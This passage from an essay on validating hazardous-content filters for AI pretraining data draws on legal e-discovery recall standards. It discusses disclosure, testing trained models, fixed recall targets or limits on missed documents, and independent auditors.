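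The other defence of 75% recall is that competent teams can reach it. Of 53 entries to TREC's interactive legal exercises between 2008 and 2010, seven did, and five of those also had at least 75% precision. That is a sensible basis for deciding what to demand of a litigant, but it provides no evidence about how much hazardous text a model can safely train on.

Lawsuits also have an opposing party that wants the missing documents and can complain to a judge. A filter developer usually defines what is hazardous, runs the filter, reads the sample and decides whether the result is good enough. The people whom a misused model might harm can't demand to see the discard sample. But the developer isn't searching on behalf of an adversary, and it has its own reasons to want the filter to work. Its incentives to do less are the cost of the audit, the delay to training and the loss of useful text (in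 the invented corpus, 92% of the removed documents are harmless).

Disclosure is also harder in hazard filtering. Under the Model Protocol, the producing party hands over copies of the responsive documents in its samples, except privileged ones. If a developer did the same with the hazardous documents its filter missed, it would gather in one file material that had been scattered among 100 million documents. Lawyers list privileged documents in a log without revealing their contents. A developer could keep a similar log of missed documents, recording each one's general subject, language, format and importance, and the likely reason the filter missed it. Only a few trusted readers would see the documents themselves.

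### Testing what the model learned

The harm from missed documents depends on what the model learns from them, which recall doesn't measure. A medical team that stops screening once its conclusion is stable has to infer what the unread studies would add, but a filter developer can test the effect of the missed documents directly by questioning the model that trained on them.

Testing the model directly is therefore stronger evidence for a filter than a stable estimate is for a medical review. If a model can't answer hazardous questions even after people try hard to draw out or restore the knowledge, low recall matters less.

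Choosing the questions is the difficult part. A medical review may need only one number, such as a test's sensitivity, and the team can decide in advance how accurate that number has to be. But nobody has a complete list of the questions a dangerous model might answer, and *Deep Ignorance* illustrates how a benchmark can miss the same things the filter misses.

A test result also applies to only one model. Another model trained on the same data, perhaps larger or trained for longer, would need a new test, but an audit of the data remains valid for both as long as the documents and the definition of hazardous text don't change. The developer can also use an audit to find problems before an expensive training run, whereas the full outcome test can only be done afterwards.

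The two kinds of evidence are most useful when they disagree, because the disagreement gives a developer a reason to look further that neither result would give alone. If the audit finds almost no missed documents but the model scores well on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the definition may be too narrow, the labels may be wrong, or the model may have pieced the knowledge together from harmless text. If the audit finds many missed documents but the model scores no better than chance, either the model learned little from the documents or the benchmark contains the wrong questions.

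### Should filters have a fixed target?

A recall target agreed in advance would stop a developer from deciding that a result is good enough after seeing it. In a lawsuit, the other side would object to that. Hazard filtering has no opposing party, so a fixed target matters more. It would also let outsiders compare developers, provided that they all used the same definition and sampling method. The target needn't be rigid. The Future Society/IEEE treat 75% recall as presumptively adequate, but even one missed document can call that into question if it is both important and unique.

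The main objection to setting a recall target is that nobody knows what level of recall would prevent harm. Recall measures the share of hazardous text that a filter removes, but the danger may depend more on the amount left in the data. A filter with 98% recall leaves 100,000 hazardous documents if there were 5 million to begin with, while one with 80% recall leaves 2,000 if there were 10,000.

A developer could also raise its recall by widening the definition of hazardous text. Suppose the developer in the example adds a category of 100,000 easily recognized documents, and the filter removes them all. Estimated recall rises from 82% to 180,000 ÷ 198,000, or 91%, although the filter still misses the same 18,000 documents.

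A limit on the number of missed documents would avoid both problems. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that an auditor can certify such a limit by sampling only the documents the process left behind, without estimating how many it found. For a filter, the upper end of the confidence interval for the number missed would have to fall below the limit. Separate limits for each hazardous subject would be better, because a small total could consist almost entirely of documents on one subject. However, these limits would be lower, so they would require larger samples.

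None of the three works proposes such limits for hazard filters, and any figure chosen now would be provisional. Setting a limit properly would require experiments that leave known numbers of hazardous documents in pretraining data and measure what models learn. Until then, the best-supported option is to fix the method of measurement and have the developer announce its own limit before the audit.

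### Who could check the filter

The Future Society/IEEE let the producing party choose the lawyers who read the validation sample. They don't require that party to disclose the sample in advance, because they assume that most lawyers follow their profession's ethical rules. Those rules don't bind a filter developer's engineers, so the case for outside checking is stronger in hazard filtering.

The closest legal parallel is a court-appointed special master, as in *Broiler Chicken*. An outsider in a similar role would choose the sample for testing a filter, supervise the labelling in a secure setting, and publish the counts, the interval and a description of what the filter missed. The developer would see the labels only once they were final.

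A government institute could check hazard filters if its staff had clearance to handle weapons-related information, though it might not be free to publish much. A private auditor would depend on fees from the companies it checked. Academics can already check filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, whose original data and code are public, but not filters that companies keep private. Rival developers would have the expertise but would probably not get access to one another's training data.

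Such a checker may not emerge by itself. Grossman and Cormack reported that, as of January 2021, no organisation certified review tools or validation protocols for e-discovery, although lawyers had been using TAR for more than a decade. Few vendors had tested their products in anything like a clinical trial. Each legal team still had to do its own checking, even though the field had courts, paying clients and motivated opponents.

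The outside audits and embedded evaluators that people proposed for AI companies in 2026 could fill the role, but only with the right access. An evaluator who tests finished models can repeat the outcome test but can't estimate how many hazardous documents the filter missed. An auditor who inspects procedures can confirm only that the developer ran a filter, and even reading every document it removed wouldn't show how many it missed. To check the filter's recall, the evaluator would need explicit authority to draw random documents from the retained training data and have independent experts read them.
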